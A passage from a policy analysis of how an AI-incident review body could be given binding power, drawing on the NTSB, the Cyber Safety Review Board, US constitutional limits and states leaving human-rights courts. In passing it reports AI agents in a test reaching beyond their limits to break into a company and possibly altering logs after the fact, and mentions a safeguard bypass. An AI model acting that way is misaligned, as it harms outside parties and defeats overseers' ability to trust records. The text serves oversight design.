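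All of this came from the companies themselves. None of the press reports of the hearing mentions the committee obtaining the agent's logs or questioning the people who designed the test. Without the logs or that questioning, the committee could not have checked why the agent had internet access, or who decided to wait 29 days before telling anyone.

The most detailed public record came from the Australian government, after a senator asked for its correspondence. The documents show delays by both the government and OpenAI. In one text message, the security chief of Services Australia said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publicise the breach without mutual consent. Parliament could read its own officials' messages to one another but had no comparable access to OpenAI's internal communications. The government has not released the full report of its own review, so outsiders have its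 18 recommendations but not all of the reasoning behind them.

The inquiries did affect policy. The joint committee wrote to the prime minister on October 12 to recommend placing independent experts inside AI companies, and the government's plan followed within a month. The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself. One would stop regulators from using certain compulsory incident reports to impose penalties. If parliament adopts that rule, a developer would have less to fear from reporting early. The regulator could still investigate independently and penalise the developer using other evidence, but for an incident like this one, most of that evidence would be in California.

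## What would make its decisions binding?

To bind a developer, a review body would need the power to issue orders that a court can enforce. American accident investigators, such as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), can compel evidence and publish findings, but another authority has to order the changes. An AI review body could copy this division and add a deadline by which the other authority must act. That is probably the best design available in the United States, but it would not be fully independent, because the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) allows the president to fire the officials who would issue the orders.

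### Four grades of legal force

OpenAI let the ExploitGym run continue after an alarm on June 27. If an outside investigator had looked into the alarm, they might have concluded that the company should suspend any test after such an alarm until someone outside the test team has reviewed it. That conclusion could have any of four levels of legal force.

| Grade | What OpenAI would have to do | If it refused | Existing example |
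|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Nothing | Bad publicity at most | NTSB recommendations to airlines and manufacturers |
| Recommendation with a public reply | Say whether it will adopt the rule, and why | Declining is lawful; silence is not | NTSB recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation |
| Order enforceable through a court | Adopt the rule or challenge the order | The authority can ask a court for penalties or an injunction | FTC orders |
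| Final judgment | Adopt the rule, with no appeal left | Contempt of court | A judgment in California's suit against OpenAI, once appeals end |

A developer with a duty to reply can still refuse a recommendation, but somebody senior has to put the reason in writing, and the next investigator can check whether it proved sound. The US Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to tell the NTSB whether the department will carry out a recommendation, and must explain any refusal. American law puts no such duty on companies, but European aviation law gives every recipient of a safety recommendation 90 days to report what it has done or explain why it will do nothing. An AI statute could easily adopt the European rule.

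A developer can still contest an order, and a court may annul it, as the EU courts can with a Commission fine. A final judgment ends the dispute between the parties, but a losing state might not comply, as the human-rights courts have found.

### What the NTSB can and cannot do

The NTSB's job is to find the probable cause of aviation accidents and other major transport disasters and to recommend ways of preventing similar ones (Associated Press, *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration*, 2026). Federal law gives its investigators the right to enter an accident site, test the wreckage and copy a company's records. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, and a federal court will enforce the subpoena. With powers like these, METR and Redwood would not have needed OpenAI to agree to their questions.

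The companies under investigation take part in the NTSB's investigations. The NTSB grants "party" status to organisations whose staff, products or operations were involved in the accident and that can supply technical experts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, takes part by right. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. The parties' engineers help establish the facts and may propose findings, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board members vote on the probable cause.

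The NTSB also controls what the parties say in public. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about a door panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737, because the company had shared unreleased details with reporters. At OpenAI in July, by contrast, the company decided what the investigators could publish.

Under the party system, a manufacturer's engineers have a reason to steer the inquiry away from their own product. The NTSB accepts this risk because it can't know every aircraft as well as the people who built it. An investigator of AI incidents would likewise know a developer's internal systems less well than the developer does, so some version of the party system is probably unavoidable.

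Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages. The NTSB's regulations apply this bar to the board's own report, which contains its findings and the probable cause. Lawyers may still use investigators' factual reports. A victim can therefore sue over the same facts but has to prove the cause independently.

The NTSB cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or rewrite a safety rule. The FAA can do all three, and it sometimes acts long before the NTSB has finished investigating. The FAA grounded 171 similar Boeing aircraft the day after the door panel blew out. The NTSB does decide appeals by pilots and mechanics whose certificates the FAA has suspended or revoked, but that work is separate from its accident investigations.

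### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB investigated for a year, published over 19,000 pages of evidence, and issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to an NTSB news release (2026).

The most disputed recommendation concerned ADS-B In, equipment that shows a crew the positions nearby aircraft broadcast. In the NTSB's simulation, it would have first warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Without it, the crew had only 19 seconds to identify the helicopter, according to the head of the pilots' union, quoted in AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* (2026). The NTSB has recommended requiring the equipment since 2008. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) notes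 that the FAA has not done so.

Leaders of two House committees then introduced the ALERT Act, with the stated aim of addressing all 50 recommendations. In a letter of February 26, 2026, signed by all four sitting board members, the NTSB (2026) told the committees that the bill would address "a few" of them and that many key provisions fell short. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had already called the claim that the bill fully addressed them "flat-out wrong." The bill required the FAA to start negotiating a rule on collision-warning equipment and allowed alternatives to built-in ADS-B In, whereas the Senate's competing ROTOR Act required ADS-B In by the end of 2031.

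The House committees met with the NTSB over several weeks and rewrote their bill, the ALERT Act. In its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), the board agreed that the March 24 text would require federal agencies to take actions that, "when completed, would address our recommendations." The earlier bill would have carried out only a few of the 50 recommendations, and the new one could carry out all of them if the agencies finish the work. The House passed it in April by 396 to 10, according to AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026).

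The bill still had to be reconciled with the ROTOR Act, which had passed the Senate but fallen one vote short in the House. In July, the NTSB was pressing for a deal (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported on November 18 that the two chambers had agreed on ADS-B In but were still negotiating over military aircraft.

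Supporters of investigators without enforcement powers can point out that the NTSB got a bill rewritten in a month just by publicly calling it inadequate. Recommendations can also work quickly. In March 2025, about six weeks after the collision, the NTSB urged the FAA to keep helicopters off a route near the airport while certain runways were in use, and the FAA did so within days.

But that depended on the FAA's willingness, and the FAA was unwilling to act on ADS-B In for 18 years. Even a much shorter delay would defeat the purpose in AI, where developers replace their main models within months. If a recommendation about testing took two years to become law, the kind of test it covered might no longer be in use.

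### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less power. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021, inside the Department of Homeland Security, to review major hacking incidents. It had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate. Its members were government officials and industry executives who served part-time.

At a Senate hearing in January 2024, the security executive Tarah Wheeler opposed giving the Cyber Safety Review Board subpoena power because its industry members could appear to use it against competitors (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). She compared the board to an NTSB that had the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive investigating crashes. She thought an independent board with full-time investigators should have subpoena power.

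The board's best work came a few months later, in a 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had cooperated voluntarily. In November 2023 it admitted to the board that its published explanation of the root cause was inaccurate, but it did not correct the explanation until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

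This is a good result for a board with no legal power over the company. But Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to cooperate and accept the criticism, because it sells a great deal of software to the US government and the hackers had read the email of senior American officials. A developer whose agents broke into a small company might feel much less pressure.

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board's. The board was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telecommunications companies, and never finished. Congress had not written the board into law, so the department could end its work without anyone else's approval. A statute would make an AI review body harder to abolish, but the government could still leave its seats empty.

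### Candour and compulsion

The main argument for separating investigation from punishment is that people will be more candid in interviews. An engineer who admits dismissing an alarm may give investigators the most useful fact in the case. If those investigators can also fine the company, its lawyers will probably advise the engineer to say as little as possible. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the 2024 hearing that the board's investigations should look for cause rather than fault.

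Aviation also protects people who report near misses. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. Without such protection, a sensible pilot would keep quiet about a mistake nobody else noticed.

The reply is that a developer can listen to the findings of a candid investigation and then change nothing. If OpenAI adopted the rule about alarms, it would lose some research time whenever a monitor raised a false alarm. If its competitors had no such rule, OpenAI would have a reason to decline it, however candid the investigation had been.

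Both sides have a point, but they are often talking about different kinds of evidence. Fear of a fine doesn't change what a log contains, as long as the owner keeps it, but what an engineer says in an interview depends heavily on who is listening. A statute could therefore compel a developer to hand over records, with heavy penalties for destroying them, and limit how employees' statements to investigators can be used.

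Investigators would need more than records. METR and Redwood could not rule out that agents had altered the logs after July 13, and investigators may need the developer's staff to tell them which files look wrong. This is the strongest reason to protect interviews even when the investigator has a subpoena.

The protection should still have limits. At the 2024 hearing, John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 technology companies, asked that any material the cyber board acquired be exempt from use in litigation and regulatory proceedings. His proposal goes much further than the rule for NTSB reports. Read broadly, it would let a developer shield a damaging log from regulators by giving it to the investigator first. A better rule would leave regulators and courts free to demand the same log from the developer.

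### Separating the investigator from the authority that issues orders

One possible compromise is to give these two jobs to different bodies, as American aviation does. The investigator would pass its factual findings, the relevant logs and its recommended changes to the authority. It would withhold interview transcripts and voluntary reports of near misses, with exceptions for immediate danger to the public and for people who lie to investigators or destroy evidence. Under a comparable arrangement for crime, the NTSB gives up the lead to the FBI if the attorney general concludes that someone may have caused an accident deliberately.

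An AI statute should depart from the aviation model in the duty to act that it places on the authority. It could give the authority 60 days to turn each recommendation into an order or publish its reasons for refusing. If the authority missed the deadline, a court could compel it to decide but could not dictate the decision. Under such a rule, the FAA could still have refused to require ADS-B In, but if the statute let victims or pilots challenge the refusal, the FAA would have had to defend it in court.

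An order normally binds only the developer it names. To impose the rule about alarms on every frontier developer, the authority would usually have to consult the public and then make a regulation. That takes longer, but competitors would bear the same cost, which removes OpenAI's best reason for objecting.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would give both jobs to one government agency. After an incident, the agency could obtain extensive access to the AI system, find the root cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. The proposal draws partly on the NTSB's investigations and the FAA's rules, but aviation keeps investigation and regulation in separate agencies. Combining them would be faster and would avoid disputes between two agencies. The drawback is that every engineer would know the investigator might later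 return with an order. The proposal also covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would miss most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

A body that can both investigate and issue orders may still issue one without investigating first. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned on July 1. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. The order had legal force, but other developers could learn little from it about what would get their own models suspended.

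In an emergency, the authority may have to act before the investigator has finished. It could issue a temporary order that lapses unless published findings support it within a few weeks. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders are similar, although under the Act the same official issues the order and writes the findings.

### Fines, juries and private assessors

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court limited the power of federal agencies to impose fines in their own proceedings. The Securities and Exchange Commission had ordered a hedge-fund manager and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty for fraud. The Court held that they had a right to a jury trial, because the penalty was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled the fraud claims that ordinary courts have long heard.

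A fine for misleading an AI investigator would closely resemble the one in *Jarkesy*, but a fine for failing to keep logs might not, because Congress would have newly created that duty. The Court used that reasoning in *Atlas Roofing* (1977) to let an agency impose penalties for workplace hazards, and *Jarkesy* narrowed that case without overruling it. An order to change a testing practice should raise no jury problem, since courts have traditionally issued such orders without a jury.

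A statute could easily avoid this limit by having the authority issue the order itself and sue in federal court when it wanted a penalty. A jury would decide whether the developer had disobeyed, and the judge could set the amount. Penalties would take longer to impose, but the developer would have to comply in the meantime unless a court suspended the order.

Congress also cannot simply hand public power to a private body. Since the 1930s the Supreme Court has let private organisations help regulate an industry when a government agency supervises them and makes the final decisions. In 2025 it upheld a federal telephone subsidy run by a private company, because the company's role was advisory and the regulator made the decisions. Lower courts have disagreed about a private authority that enforces safety rules in horse racing, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider.

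The FRONTIER Act's licensed private assessors, called IVOs, only advise as long as developers may lawfully reject their recommendations. If the Under Secretary later issued rules making those recommendations compulsory, IVOs would start to look like private regulators. To avoid this, the statute should require a government official to review the evidence before signing an order, and let that official change or reject the recommendation. The official would need enough staff to do this properly, or the review would be a formality.

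### The president's power to fire

The president's power to remove officials is the hardest of these limits to draft around. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect members of the FTC from dismissal without cause. The Court classed several of the FTC's powers as executive, including making rules, suing companies, and requiring a business to obey an order "on pain of monetary penalties" before a court has heard the case. An authority that orders developers to change their practices would have much the same powers, so the president could fire its members over a decision he disliked.

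The outcome is less certain for a body that only investigates. The opinion contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which an earlier case had treated as an aid to Congress. It also says that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. An AI board that only gathered evidence and published reports might therefore keep its protection.

Recent dismissals at the NTSB suggest that Congress shouldn't count on this. President Trump dismissed one board member, Alvin Brown, in 2025 and another, Todd Inman, in March 2026. The White House accused Inman of drinking on the job and harassing staff, which he denied (Los Angeles Times, *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct*, 2026). Brown sued, and a federal judge in Washington dismissed his case, relying on *Slaughter* (Hoff, *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal*,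 2026).

*Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, says the judge acknowledged that the firing violated the NTSB's statute but found that the statute's protection against removal could not override the Constitution. She listed accident investigation among the NTSB's executive functions, along with assisting law enforcement and issuing binding regulations. Other courts do not have to follow her ruling, and they might uphold the protection for a board that does not issue binding regulations. But if investigating accidents is executive work by itself, removing the other functions would not help.

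Congress could place the investigator in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, whose head the president cannot fire. The investigator could then investigate and recommend but not issue orders, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. This limit fits the divided design well, since that design has someone else issue the orders.

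A federal judge could issue the orders, as under Anthropic's draft bill. Federal judges serve for life and the president cannot dismiss them, but an executive official would still have to decide whether to bring the case. Congress might also create a specialist tribunal like the Tax Court. *Slaughter* left open whether the president can fire the judges of such courts, but other officials probably cannot gain the same treatment by calling their work judicial. On October 19, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a fired labor board member who made that argument (Naham, 2026, *SCOTUS rejects Trump-fired board member claiming judge-like 'protections' for 'unpopular' moves*). The refusal set no precedent, but it left the firing in place.

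If Congress prefers an executive agency, it should assume the president controls the agency and make interference visible. The statute could require the agency to publish its reasons for every order and every refusal, and let courts review a decision to revoke an order. A president could still fire the official in charge, but the successor would have to defend any change of course in court.

The statute should also say what happens if a court strikes down a protection against removal. Courts have usually deleted the protection and left the agency's powers intact, so a body that Congress designed to be independent could issue orders under the president's control. Congress could provide that the body's power to issue orders would then pass to a federal court, which would issue them on the government's application.

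A state could avoid the problem, because the president cannot remove state officials. Subject to the state's constitution, California could give a board's members fixed terms and let the board order changes at OpenAI or Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would probably override such a law.

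## What happened when human-rights courts let states opt in and leave?

Most states that accepted a regional human-rights court have stayed, but those that left often did so to escape a particular case or a series of unwelcome rulings. Leaving protected them much better from future cases than from pending ones, because the courts in Europe, the Americas and Africa all claimed the power to finish cases that had begun before a state's exit took effect. The courts had much less power to make a departed state obey. Russia, for example, owes more than €3 billion under European Court judgments and has stopped communicating about them.

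All three courts had to persuade states to accept their jurisdiction and then decide what to do when a state withdrew its acceptance. A review body that depended on the consent of AI developers, or of their home states, would face the same two problems.

### Europe's optional clauses

The European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950. Its members all belong to the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation separate from the EU. At first, a state that ratified the Convention promised to respect the rights in it, and other states could complain to the European Commission of Human Rights if it broke that promise. A state could also choose to let individuals petition the Commission, under Article 25, and to accept the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights, under Article 46. The Court started work in 1959.

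Britain ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1951 but did not accept individual petitions or the Court's compulsory jurisdiction for almost 15 years. On December 7, 1965, Prime Minister Harold Wilson told the House of Commons that his government would accept both for an initial three years (Hansard, 1965). Britain's declaration on individual petitions ran from January 14, 1966 to January 13, 1969. It covered only petitions submitted after January 13, 1966, and it excluded Britain's overseas territories.

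A short, narrow acceptance like this let the government see how the system worked before committing to more. If it disliked the results, it could let the declaration expire without breaking any promise, but it chose to renew. The 1969 renewal also covered certain overseas territories, and *Declarations by the Government of the United Kingdom* (1980) extended acceptance for another fixed period. By then the Court had ruled against Britain several times, including over the interrogation of detainees in Northern Ireland.

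Turkey took longer and attached more conditions. It ratified the Convention in 1954 but accepted individual petitions only on January 28, 1987, "subject to certain conditions", according to the Commission's opinion in *Loizidou v. Turkey* (Nørgaard, Jörundsson and colleagues, 1993). It accepted the Court's jurisdiction on January 22, 1990, but only for acts within its own borders. That condition would have excluded northern Cyprus, which Turkish troops had occupied since 1974.

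Titina Loizidou, a Cypriot who could not reach her land in the north, had petitioned in July 1989. In *Case of Loizidou v. Turquie* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held that the territorial condition was invalid but the rest of the declaration remained valid, so Turkey was bound as if it had never written the condition.

Turkey had some reason to complain, because it had offered a limited acceptance and the Court held it to a wider one. But if every state could choose which of its actions the Court might examine, each would probably exclude the worst. Turkey stayed in the system, though it took until 2003 to pay Loizidou the damages the Court had awarded in 1998. Its 1987 application to join what is now the EU gave it a strong reason to stay.

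Protocol 11, an amendment to the Convention, ended the options on November 1, 1998. It abolished the Commission, let individuals apply directly to a full-time Court, and made the Court's jurisdiction compulsory for every party. Europe made this change after states had got used to the Court's jurisdiction, and with the agreement of each one. All 22 states that belonged to the Convention in 1990 had already accepted individual petitions, and Protocol 11 could take effect only once every party had ratified it.

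### Two exits from the European system

A state can still leave the whole Convention under Article 58, after five years as a party and on six months' notice. It remains answerable for any violation it committed before its exit took effect. A state that stops being a member of the Council of Europe also stops being a party to the Convention, on the same conditions.

Greece was the first to leave. Army officers seized power there in April 1967, and Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case that September. Greece had accepted neither individual petitions nor the Court, so only other states could complain, and only to the Commission. In late 1969 the Commission found that the regime was torturing political prisoners. On December 12, as the other members were about to vote on suspending it, Greece announced that it was leaving the Council of Europe and the Convention.

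In April 1970, while Greece's notice period was still running, the Council's Committee of Ministers, in which every member government sits, endorsed the Commission's findings. That month the three Scandinavian states filed a second complaint, about defendants on trial before a military court in Athens. Greece's exit took effect on June 13, but the Commission held that it could continue with the second complaint. The officers stayed in power until 1974, when their regime collapsed for other reasons, and Greece rejoined within months.

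The Council of Europe expelled Russia on March 16, 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The following week, the European Court of Human Rights (2022) decided in plenary session that, under Article 58 of the European Convention on Human Rights, Russia would remain a party for six more months, until September 16, and that the Court could hear complaints about anything Russia did up to that date. On September 16, 17,450 applications against Russia were pending, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022).

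In June 2022 Russia's parliament passed a law that let the authorities stop enforcing any judgments the European Court of Human Rights made after March 15, as Agence Europe's *Russia is no longer State Party to European Convention on Human Rights* (2022) reported. The Court still heard cases against Russia, and in 2025 it decided one brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands that covered the shooting down of flight MH17 in 2014 and Russia's conduct in Ukraine up to September 2022.

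The Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions* (2026) shows that the Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out judgments, closed 133 Russian cases in 2021, three in 2022 and none in the next three years. Over the same period, the number awaiting execution rose from 1,942 to 3,025. The Court's continuing jurisdiction has therefore given victims an official finding and a debt that accrues interest, but so far hardly any money they can collect.

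### Peru tries to leave only the court

The American Convention on Human Rights has a similar optional clause. Under Article 62, a state that has ratified the treaty may declare that it accepts the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. It may do so for a limited period or only for particular cases. Peru accepted the court's jurisdiction in January 1981 for an unspecified period.

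In 1999 two cases against the government of President Alberto Fujimori reached the Court. The first was brought over the treatment of Baruch Ivcher, an Israeli-born businessman who controlled a television channel. After the channel broadcast reports of torture by army intelligence, the authorities stripped him of his Peruvian nationality, which he needed to own a broadcaster. The second concerned three judges of Peru's Constitutional Court, whom Congress had removed after they opposed a law that would have let Fujimori run for a third term. The Court had also angered the government in May 1999 by ordering a new trial for four Chileans whom a military court had convicted of treason.

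On July 9, 1999, Peru notified the Organization of American States, the treaty's parent body, that it was withdrawing its declaration. It intended to leave the Court but stay in the Convention. It said the withdrawal took effect immediately and covered every case in which it had not yet filed an answer. The Constitutional Court case had been filed a week earlier. On August 4, two officials from Peru's embassy returned the Ivcher file to the Court.

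Peru's position was not absurd. Nobody had forced it to make the declaration, and many lawyers thought that a state could take back an optional acceptance. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Ivcher-Bronstein v. Peru* (1999), unanimously rejected the withdrawal all the same. Its reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. A court has the power to decide whether it has jurisdiction, so Peru could not settle the question by returning the papers.
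2. Neither the Convention nor Peru's own declaration provided for withdrawing the declaration.
3. The Convention did provide one way out. Under Article 78, a state may denounce the whole treaty on one year's notice.
4. A human-rights treaty protects individuals, so a state cannot treat its promises as a bargain with other states that it may revise at will.
5. Even if a state could withdraw the declaration alone, it would have to give notice, and the law of treaties suggests at least 12 months.

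The argument depends mostly on the third step. A treaty that provides one way to leave may well be meant to exclude others, but the drafters may also never have considered the question. The Court resolved this by asking which reading would better protect the people the treaty was for. It ruled the same way in the Constitutional Court case on the same day.

Peru sent both judgments back to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Four days later, the Court wrote to the Secretary General of the Organization of American States about the return, in its *Note of September 28, 1999, from the Court to the Secretary General* (1999). Peru also announced that it would not take part in the two cases, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which had brought them.

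The standoff ended because the government changed. Fujimori fled to Japan in November 2000, and his successors resumed cooperation with the Court in January 2001. The Court decided both cases against Peru within weeks. If Fujimori had stayed in office, the 1999 rulings would have been just as legally sound, but Ivcher might have waited much longer for his television channel.

### Trinidad and Tobago, and Venezuela

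Two other states left by the route the Convention does provide. Trinidad and Tobago gave notice of withdrawal on May 26, 1998, before the Court had decided any case against it. In 1993 the Privy Council in London, the country's highest court of appeal, had held that executing a prisoner after more than five years on death row would probably be inhuman punishment. Petitions to international bodies could take up much of those five years, so the government concluded that it could not carry out death sentences while prisoners had access to the Inter-American system.

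Trinidad's exit from the American Convention on Human Rights took effect a year after it gave notice. In June 1999 it hanged Joey Ramiah, although the Inter-American Court had ordered it to keep him alive while his petition was pending. In 2002 the Court ruled that Trinidad's mandatory death penalty violated the Convention and that Ramiah's execution was unlawful. The Court had jurisdiction because the treaty still bound Trinidad when the prisoners in the case were sentenced. The government has largely ignored the ruling.

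Venezuela's exit was more of a direct response to the Court. President Hugo Chávez's government had accused the Court of bias for years. In June 2012 the Court ruled that Venezuela had held Raúl Díaz Peña, a man convicted over bombings at diplomatic missions in Caracas, in inhuman conditions. Venezuela denounced the Convention that September, citing the case. The exit took effect on September 10, 2013, but the Court still decides cases about events before that date.

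### Africa's easier exit

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, in Arusha, Tanzania, makes it simpler to leave. A state that ratifies the Court's founding protocol accepts cases brought by other states and by the African Commission, a separate monitoring body. Individuals and most non-governmental organisations can sue the state only if it has also made a declaration under Article 34(6). Twelve states have done so. In 2025 Tunisia became the fifth to withdraw its declaration, which left seven in force, according to the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights (*Centre for Human Rights expresses concern about Tunisia's withdrawal of access*, 2025).

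Rwanda was the first state to leave. Victoire Ingabire, an opposition leader, had returned in 2010 after 17 years abroad to register her party. Prosecutors charged her with spreading genocide ideology and aiding terrorism, among other offences. The courts sentenced her to eight years in prison and later raised the sentence to 15. She took her case to the African Court in October 2014, and the Court set a hearing for March 4, 2016. On February 29, Rwanda notified the African Union that it was withdrawing its declaration, then asked the Court to suspend every case against it. The government said that convicted genocide fugitives were exploiting the declaration, and it denied any link to Ingabire.

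The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights held the hearing without Rwanda, then adjourned all Rwandan cases while it considered the withdrawal. On June 3, 2016, it ruled in *Ingabire Victoire Umuhoza v. Republic of Rwanda* that Rwanda could withdraw its declaration, because the declaration was an optional act of a sovereign state and separate from the protocol. But Rwanda had to give a year's notice, because the declaration had created rights for individuals, who needed time to rely on them. The Court also ruled that the withdrawal had no effect on pending cases.

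The first holding is the opposite of the one in Ivcher. Both courts had to decide whether a state could withdraw an optional declaration when the treaty did not mention withdrawal. The Inter-American judges started from the purpose of the treaty and found no right to withdraw, while the African judges started from state sovereignty and found that states had that right.

The one-year period is less well supported than the rest of the ruling. Two of the 11 judges dissented on when the withdrawal should take effect. According to an opinion attached to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights' ruling, the majority chose the period "tersely and without any explanation." The majority had held that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties did not apply to the declaration, but then borrowed that convention's 12-month notice period. The majority also quoted a passage from the Ivcher judgment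 as the Inter-American Court's holding, though it was the Inter-American Commission's argument. A year is still reasonable, and the Inter-American Court did say that an immediate exit would be impossible in any event. But the judges would not have had to choose a period if the court's founding statute had stated one.

Rwanda's withdrawal took effect on March 1, 2017. The Court decided Ingabire's case that November and found that Rwanda had violated her rights (Mbori, 2018, *Ingabire Victoire Umuhoza v. The Republic of Rwanda*). She left prison in 2018 through a presidential pardon.

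The next three withdrawals came within six months. Tanzania, which hosts the Court and had the most cases against it, withdrew in November 2019 and complained that the Court had disregarded the conditions in Tanzania's declaration. Benin followed in March 2020, after rulings in favour of an exiled opposition businessman and an order in a private dispute over a bank debt. Côte d'Ivoire withdrew at the end of April 2020, about a week after the Court ordered it to suspend an arrest warrant for Guillaume Soro, a former prime minister who planned to run for president.

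Tunisia gave no official reason for the withdrawal, according to International IDEA's *Tunisia withdraws individuals' and NGOs' access to African Court* (2025). In 2022 the Court had ordered Tunisia to repeal the decrees by which President Kais Saied took over most of the state's powers. In May 2023 the families of detained opposition figures asked the Court to order the detainees' release (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

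### What the exits have in common

| State | What it left, or tried to leave | What came before | Notice given | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | The whole Convention | Findings of torture; a looming vote on suspension | December 1969 | June 1970 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | The whole Convention | Petitions that delayed executions | May 1998 | May 1999 |
| Peru | The Court only | An order for a retrial; two new cases | July 1999 | Never; the Court rejected it |
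| Venezuela | The whole Convention | A ruling on prison conditions | September 2012 | September 2013 |
| Rwanda | Individual access | A hearing days away | February 2016 | March 2017 |
| Tanzania | Individual access | Many cases by individuals | November 2019 | November 2020 |
| Benin | Individual access | Orders in political and commercial cases | March 2020 | March 2021 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Individual access | An order to suspend an arrest warrant | April 2020 | April 2021 |
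| Russia | The whole Convention | Expulsion over the invasion of Ukraine | March 2022 | September 2022 |
| Tunisia | Individual access | Orders on presidential powers; a case about detained opponents | March 2025 | March 2026 |

Russia is the clear exception, because the other governments expelled it. In most of the other cases, the timing suggests that the government wanted to avoid a particular set of judges, though governments rarely admit this, and Rwanda and Tunisia did not. Many states also lost cases and stayed, as Britain and Turkey did for decades, so an adverse ruling is better seen as a common trigger for leaving than as a sufficient cause.

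Several of the rulings that governments resented most were interim orders, which courts issue while a case is pending. One required Côte d'Ivoire to suspend the warrant immediately, in the run-up to an election. Governments have only a few days to decide whether to obey an interim order, whereas they can negotiate for years over how to comply with a final judgment.

States also seem less likely to withdraw when they have to give up more to do so. In Africa, a state can stop individuals from bringing cases and stay in good standing in the wider system, and five of 12 states have done so. In the Americas, a state that wants to leave the Court has to give up the whole Convention, and only two of the 25 states that ratified it have. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the regions' politics are very different. The stricter rule also has a drawback, because when a state does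 leave, its people lose the treaty as well as the court.

The three systems differ in how they treat events that come to light after an exit. In Europe, whether the Court can hear a complaint depends on when the act took place, so Russians could still bring new cases after September 2022 about events before that date. In Africa, it depends on when the complaint is filed. International IDEA notes that individuals lost the right to file cases against Tunisia from March 2026. A Tunisian who had not filed by then was generally too late, even if the violation had happened years before.

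### Do the states that stay obey?

The judgments of all three courts formally bind the states concerned. The European figures are the most detailed, and they show that the system works slowly for most members and hardly at all for a few. The Committee of Ministers closes a case when it is satisfied that the state has done everything the judgment requires. According to the Council of Europe, the committee closed 949 cases in 2025 and received 921 new ones, with 3,889 still open at the end of the year.

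Compensating one person is usually easier than resolving a "leading" case, which typically exposes a fault in a state's laws or institutions that will produce more victims until somebody fixes it. The committee closed 194 leading cases in 2025, a fifth more than the year before, but 1,162 remained open, 526 of them for more than five years.

Some reforms take years, so a low closure rate does not always mean defiance. Ukraine closed 97 cases while at war. Six countries account for about 65% of all open cases against member states.

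A state can also stop cooperating without leaving. Azerbaijan has 397 open cases, about a tenth of the total. It last wrote to the committee in March 2025 and had not replied to any of the committee's appeals by the end of that year. Turkey attends and talks, but at the end of 2025 it was still holding Osman Kavala, a philanthropist whose release the Court ordered in 2019. The committee has discussed his case at every meeting. The committee can send a state back to the Court for not complying, as it did with Turkey over Kavala. The members can ultimately expel a state, but that would end the Court's authority over anything the state did afterwards.

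The other two courts supervise compliance themselves and count it in different ways, so their totals are not directly comparable with the European ones. The Inter-American Court often orders a state both to pay and to investigate and prosecute those responsible. States have generally been much more willing to pay than to investigate or prosecute. Full compliance with the African Court is even rarer. The usual example is Burkina Faso, which paid compensation to the family of the murdered journalist Norbert Zongo.

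### How companies differ from states

The biggest difference between a state and an AI developer is that a company is not sovereign. If Congress puts OpenAI under a review body's jurisdiction by statute, OpenAI cannot withdraw. The history of these courts is therefore a poor guide to how a developer would behave under a compulsory domestic law, but a better guide to how it would behave if it had consented to review, or how its home state would behave after joining a treaty it could leave.

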